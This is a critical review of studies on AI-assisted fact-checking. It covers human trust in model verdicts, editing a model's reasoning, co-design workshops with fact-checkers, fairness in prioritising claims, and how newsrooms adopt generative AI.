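For *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues recruited 208 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They were not professional fact-checkers. Each judged a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The verdicts were wrong for half the claims. Participants could open two evidence documents beside each claim and had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

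The researchers compared three versions of the system. One explained its verdict, one explained why it was certain or uncertain, and one gave only the verdict and a certainty score. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect how often people accepted the AI's advice (p = 0.164).

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
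| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| All participants | 73% | 36% |

People therefore accepted correct advice about 38 percentage points more often than wrong advice, a large effect (partial η² = 0.50), but they still accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, then out of 100 claims they would send about 24 correct verdicts and 6 of the 10 wrong ones for more research, and accept the other 4 wrong ones. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how long the extra research took.

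These figures do not quite measure calibrated trust as the survey defines it. Someone who asks for more research has declined the AI's verdict but may not have a better one. Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true or false, but they changed the question after early trials with three people, who often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. Participants could do the same in step 3 of the survey's protocol, so right answers there might be weak evidence about trust in the tool.

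Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people judge AI output. This is plausible, but every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made. No group worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether the system helped at all.

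The relationship between trust and behaviour is also unclear. Across all participants, those who said they trusted the system more also accepted its advice more often (r = 0.425). Yet the reported correlations within all three explanation groups are negative. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they accepted advice, so these results are hard to reconcile, and one set of figures may be a mistake.

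The researchers removed the names of the sources to prevent bias. Some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and some took statistics as a sign of credibility. A professional would normally want to know who produced the statistics.

### Correcting a model's reasoning

In *CO-FACTCHECKER*, Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a fact-checker correct the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes out before giving a verdict. The fact-checker comments on these steps in ordinary language, and a second model uses the comments to delete steps, rewrite them or add guidance. The reasoning model then continues from the edited text and produces a new verdict. In one example, a model had relied on an unreliable source and wrongly accepted a claim about a gun ban, when the facts concerned only a ban on assault weapons.

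The alternative is an ordinary conversation, in which the model's mistake stays in the text it reads before answering again. Sahnan and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for editing. They assume that while a mistaken step remains, the expected error is at least *L* + *β*, where *L* is the lowest error possible once the step is removed and *β* is greater than zero. Only an edit can remove the step, so the best possible edit must have a lower expected error than the best possible conversation. The assumption already contains most of this conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out how large *β* is for a real model and whether the edits are any good.

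Their main experiments used another language model in place of the fact-checker. On 987 claims, the system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.17 without feedback to 0.28 with editing. But the simulated expert could read the published fact-check, so this gain mostly shows that the system could use hints from a source that had the answer. Conversation with the same expert scored 0.24, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods ran from −0.04 to 0.12. On 172 claims that were neither fully true nor fully false, editing scored 0.32 and conversation 0.28, and the interval for the difference again included zero. Editing's advantage on those claims was 8 points with a 14-billion-parameter model but 2 points with a 70-billion-parameter model, so it may matter less as models improve.

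The human test included two professionals from leading fact-checking organisations and three researchers in the field. Each worked on a claim with both methods, giving three rounds of feedback. Overall they preferred editing and found it easier, although one was more comfortable with conversation and another could not correct the model after it misunderstood a comment. Asked whether working with AI would make verification faster, they gave 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential" and 4 meant "Mostly yes". This rating is five people's opinion about speed, as Sahnan and colleagues did not compare either method with checking a claim without AI.

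The participants also complained that the model confused what someone had said with a journalist's interpretation of it, and speculated when the evidence was incomplete. The instructions had told them to treat the supplied evidence as sufficient. In a newsroom they could have looked for more evidence, and they wanted a system that would search again in response to their comments.

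## What fact-checkers asked for and which tools they use

Das and colleagues urged researchers to involve fact-checkers early, and three of the survey's four authors helped run a study that did. For *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, Liu, Das, Lease and four colleagues (2023) held workshops with 22 professional fact-checkers from nine countries, including the United States, South Africa, Nepal and Mexico. They used co-design, in which the intended users help invent and specify a tool before anyone builds it. The study appeared in 2024 at CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

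### From a need to a specification

Most participants knew little about programming. In earlier co-design studies, people like them had tended to produce general principles or speculative ideas. Liu and colleagues therefore taught participants some NLP before asking for ideas, in a three-step process they called "Matchmaking for AI".

1. In a workshop of an hour and a half, each fact-checker described four claims from past work, including a difficult one and one whose verdict had come as a surprise. They used one of these to explain their job to a designer, stage by stage, and said where existing tools fell short.
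2. An NLP researcher joined them for a second workshop, which lasted two hours and which 20 of the 22 attended. The fact-checker tried eight "AI probes", each consisting of a simple diagram of a technique and a demonstration. One probe sorted sentences into types of claim, another turned ambiguous terms into questions, and another judged whether a claim was true. Four ran on working software, while the other four showed a prepared mixture of right and wrong results.
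3. In the rest of that workshop, they matched the techniques to the fact-checker's problems. For each idea they filled in a form covering the need, the technique, the data, the inputs and outputs, the interface and the method of evaluation.

Fact-checkers often publish fact sheets before elections, but they have to guess which falsehoods will circulate, using intuition or a long analysis of social media. A participant from India wanted to know the likely topics three months in advance. One proposed tool was a generative model that would take a type of event, such as an election, and list likely false claims, perhaps ranked by probability. A timeline would show past claims and fact-checks beside the predictions. To build the model, researchers would need a dataset that paired past events with the false claims that followed them. The same participant suggested testing the model by training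 it on older claims, holding back those from a known source, and seeing whether it could produce them.

This is specific enough for a developer to start work, but the test is incomplete. A model that produced thousands of claims would probably include many of the held-back ones, and a fact-checker would have to read the whole list. Researchers would need to limit the number of predictions and use a model whose training data ended before the event, since otherwise it might reproduce claims from that data.

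The workshops led to 11 ideas:

| Stage of work | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting false claims before an event |
| Monitoring | Identifying the wider narratives behind claims; tracking the credibility of social media users |
| Selecting claims | Adding context to ambiguous claims; filters that fact-checkers can adjust; warnings about personal bias |
| Investigating | Drafting briefs; finding the right official database and search terms for a statistic |
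| Writing | Analysing how readers respond; drafting reports; critiquing and editing reports |

Only three of the ideas are about selecting claims, and none is a tool for deciding whether a claim is true. This is partly because Liu and colleagues listed ideas that were new or met an unmet need and moved the less original ones to an appendix, so topics that NLP researchers had already covered were less likely to appear. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers had missed than of what fact-checkers wanted most.

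The idea for a bias warning came from fact-checkers' doubts about their own choices. The tool would show them which topics and sources they had been favouring. One American thought her personal interests had sometimes drawn her away from local claims that readers would have found harder to check themselves. A participant from New Zealand worried that the tool would create false equivalence if it prompted fact-checkers to balance their choices when all the false claims were coming from one party.

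Participants also wanted help with briefs, the short internal documents they use to pitch a claim to their editors. AI could write a first draft and suggest questions to investigate. For a claim that members of the Muslim Brotherhood had openly said they wanted war with Israel, the questions might include who had said so, when and where. NLP researchers had already built a generator of "fact-checking briefs", but they designed it for crowd workers, and its output differed in content and format from newsroom briefs. For finished articles, participants imagined software that would check whether evidence supported every part of a verdict and generate counterarguments to the writer's conclusions to expose confirmation bias.

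Liu and colleagues did not build or test any of these tools, so the study cannot show that the ideas would save time or improve accuracy. Participants had time to develop only about two ideas in each final session, and nobody asked them afterwards to rank the full list. The designers and NLP researchers in the workshops also co-wrote the paper. They encouraged participants to start from problems in their own work, but the probes still influenced the results. The idea of critiquing articles, for instance, came from a probe that did much the same thing. The researchers focused on text and left out images and video, which they acknowledged were important to fact-checkers.

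### Virality and harm

Someone still has to decide how much weight an adjustable filter should give to virality. A widely shared falsehood can mislead more people, but Das and colleagues warned in the survey that ranking claims by virality can miss falsehoods aimed at minorities. A claim can reach most of a small community without ranking high overall.

Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, tested a related worry with a simulation. They used the follower network of real Twitter accounts but simulated the posts and people's beliefs. About three quarters of the accounts belonged to a majority community, and the rest to a minority community or a small group of experts. The simulation included two topics, one that mattered more to the majority and one that mattered more to the minority.

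In the simulation, a model learned from labelled examples which claims were worth checking. Fact-checkers then examined the claims it ranked highest, and any they found false disappeared from the network. Neumann and Wolczynski measured how much this reduced false beliefs in each community, giving more weight to the topics each person cared about. They varied three parts of the process, and the figures in the table can be compared only within each part.

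| What varied | Method | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims used for training | Most viral overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Most viral in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| People who labelled them | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | The community that knew the topic best | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
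| Claims sent to fact-checkers | Top claims overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Top claims on each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

The majority gained more than the minority under every method. Training on the most viral claims overall gave a more equal result than training on the same number from each community, which seems to contradict the survey's warning. However, the minority gained more when each community supplied the same number of claims. The result was less equal because the majority's gain grew even more. Sending fact-checkers the top claims on each topic was the only change that raised the minority's gain and lowered the majority's, and it reduced the average gain across the network from 0.030 to 0.025.

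The simulation is weak evidence about what would happen if fact-checkers stopped using virality, because every version of the system ranked claims by multiplying their predicted checkworthiness by their predicted virality, and only the training examples changed. It is also puzzling that the labels of simulated people who understood a topic produced the largest gains, since according to the paper these people tended to mark the topic's true claims for checking rather than its false ones. That description may contain a mistake. Neumann and Wolczynski offer their figures for ranking the methods and do not expect the same values in a real network.

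Fact-checkers could instead choose claims by the harm they might do. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a method based on three questions. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? Do those people have the means and motivation to act? Virality is a better guide to some harms than to others. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a restaurant in Washington, but it took only one of them to attack the place, whereas a damaging consumer boycott would need thousands of people.

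Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried this method since 2024, including people from Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact. University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers who studied the 2024 trial thought the method could help fact-checkers focus limited resources on urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones, who devised it, acknowledges that researchers still need to compare its forecasts with real events and that getting different users to apply it consistently is hard. The method may also be hard to use at the start of an investigation, when a checker does not yet know whether the claim is false.

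### A prototype for choosing claims

Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2025), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, built a working version of an adjustable filter and studied how 16 people from six countries used it. Fourteen were full-time journalists who checked facts, and the other two were researchers who had previously done so.

The researchers listed ten factors from earlier work: whether a claim is checkable, likely to be false, harmful, of public interest, widespread, urgent, easy to believe, difficult to verify or already checked, and whether a fact-check may give it unwanted publicity. The prototype covered the first four. Classifiers trained on tweets about Covid-19 estimated the probability that a claim met each criterion, and were right about 70–75% of the time. Participants used sliders to give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1. They could also add a criterion, such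 as whether a claim quoted famous people, by describing it in ordinary language, and GPT-3.5 would score the tweets against it.

If *w*ᵢ is the weight of a criterion and *p*ᵢ the probability that the claim meets it, then

score = Σ (*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ)².

The researchers squared the terms to make the ranking respond more strongly to the sliders. Squaring also favours claims that do very well on one criterion over claims that do fairly well on several. With two weights set to 1, a claim with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.90, while a claim with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.72. One participant instead wanted claims that ranked highly on several criteria to appear at the very top.

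Fact-checkers in earlier interviews had described no systematic way of choosing claims. When Liu, Gwizdka and Lease compared participants' slider movements with their explanations, they found a three-level hierarchy. A claim first had to meet a prerequisite, usually verifiability. Participants then considered factors that depended on the context, often harm and public interest together, and gave the remaining factors little or no weight. Eight participants showed all three levels, six showed part of the pattern, and two showed no hierarchy.

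Three participants from India put harm before verifiability. One of them would respond to a very harmful opinion by publishing other relevant opinions, even if there was no fact to check. Participants also differed over whether to check harmful claims that few people had seen. A South African participant feared that a fact-check would give such a claim more publicity. One of the Indian participants would still check it, reasoning that if the newsroom was discussing the claim, other people probably were too.

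The evidence for the hierarchy is suggestive at best, because participants moved each slider only two or three times on average and the researchers assigned the levels by hand. But if the hierarchy is right, a weighted sum represents these decisions poorly, since a harmful claim that nobody can verify may still rank highly. The researchers' original design, which removed any claim that failed a chosen criterion, would fit the hierarchy better but carry the same risk as filtering out opinions.

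Participants' ratings of the criteria also differed from how they set the sliders. They rated the importance of public interest 4.5 out of 5, about the same as the other criteria, but gave it an average weight of 0.39, compared with 0.77 for verifiability. Every tweet was about Covid-19, so the public-interest slider may have made little difference to the results.

Each participant also used a version with a single slider for checkworthiness. They rated the four-slider version 4.62 out of 5 for investigating claims by several criteria, compared with 3.38 for the single slider, but it is not clear that it led them to better claims. With each version, every participant chose the three claims they considered most worth checking. An average of 2.06 of these had turned up before they added a custom GPT-3.5 filter to the four-slider version, compared with 1.44 for the single slider (p = 0.04),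 though the paper's text calls this gain insignificant. The difference reflects when participants found their chosen claims, not how good those claims were.

The custom filters made no significant difference to the number of claims participants selected. In the four-slider version, people made an average of 0.50 searches after adding a filter, down from 2.56 before. This could be because the filter saved them work, or because they had already finished searching. Several also found it hard to tell the model what they wanted, though this may be easier with newer models.

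### The tools in use

All 16 participants had used social media monitoring tools, and 11 had used tools made for fact-checking, such as Full Fact's. Ten said at least 60% of the claims they checked came from one of these tools. These figures are probably higher than for the profession as a whole, because the researchers looked for people at organisations with technology partners.

In their August 2025 paper, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease list some of this support as suspended, namely the monitoring tool CrowdTangle and Meta's fact-checking partnership, but don't say which countries this affected. The partnership had given organisations software for finding claims on Facebook and Instagram. Participants from non-profit organisations said financial incentives led them to prioritise claims that platforms had asked them to check. An organisation that loses such a partnership may therefore lose income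 as well as a tool. Some participants resented the arrangement, and two said pressure from platforms had turned them from journalists into content moderators.

Technology companies have also funded research on which claims to check. The Facebook Journalism Project and the Google News Initiative helped fund the work behind the harm-based method, and Google's programme supported one of the trials in 2024. Cunliffe-Jones says the original funders had no influence on the research.

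Fact-checkers had fairly consistent expectations of their tools before generative AI became common. For *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, Dierickx and Lindén (2023) interviewed 14 fact-checkers and three newsroom managers in Northern and Western Europe. The interviewees wanted tools that explained their results and kept a person involved, and they judged technology by whether it helped them do their jobs.

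*The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (Wolfe and Mitra, 2024) records how organisations first used generative AI. Wolfe and Mitra interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations in 19 countries between October 2023 and January 2024.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | Transcription, translation, summarising documents, writing search queries, polishing text |
| In development | Catching errors before publication, challenging an article's assumptions, chatbots for readers, live fact-checking |
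| Envisioned | Drafting fact-checks, detecting AI-generated content, tracing where a claim first appeared, predicting how audiences will respond |

The table gives the most advanced stage that any organisation had reached, so a task listed as in use may have been in use at only a few. Even so, some teams were already building tools that resembled ideas from the co-design workshops. One interviewee's team gave ChatGPT the top 200 headlines from websites known for misinformation and received a summary of the main narratives by email every six hours. A newsroom in Sudan was developing a way for a model to check an article for inaccurate assumptions. Interviewees were much less enthusiastic about letting AI write fact-checks, and many were deeply uncomfortable with the idea.

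All the interviewees insisted that a person review AI-generated material before publication, and two said that 90% accuracy was not enough. This review could cancel out the time saved by using AI. One interviewee said finding information without ChatGPT was just as quick, since they would have to check its answer anyway.

Many organisations also lacked money. Donors often paid for specific projects, which might leave nothing for developing a model. A company with seven employees expected that it couldn't afford another fact-checker's tool, and an organisation in the global south was looking for funds to buy the basic version of a chatbot that colleagues in Spain used. Interviewees said people with the right skills could earn far more elsewhere. Several also said the models worked poorly in African languages.

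Models have improved greatly since these interviews, so the complaints about accuracy and languages may be out of date. The financial problems could persist even with better models, especially for organisations that relied on payments from platforms.
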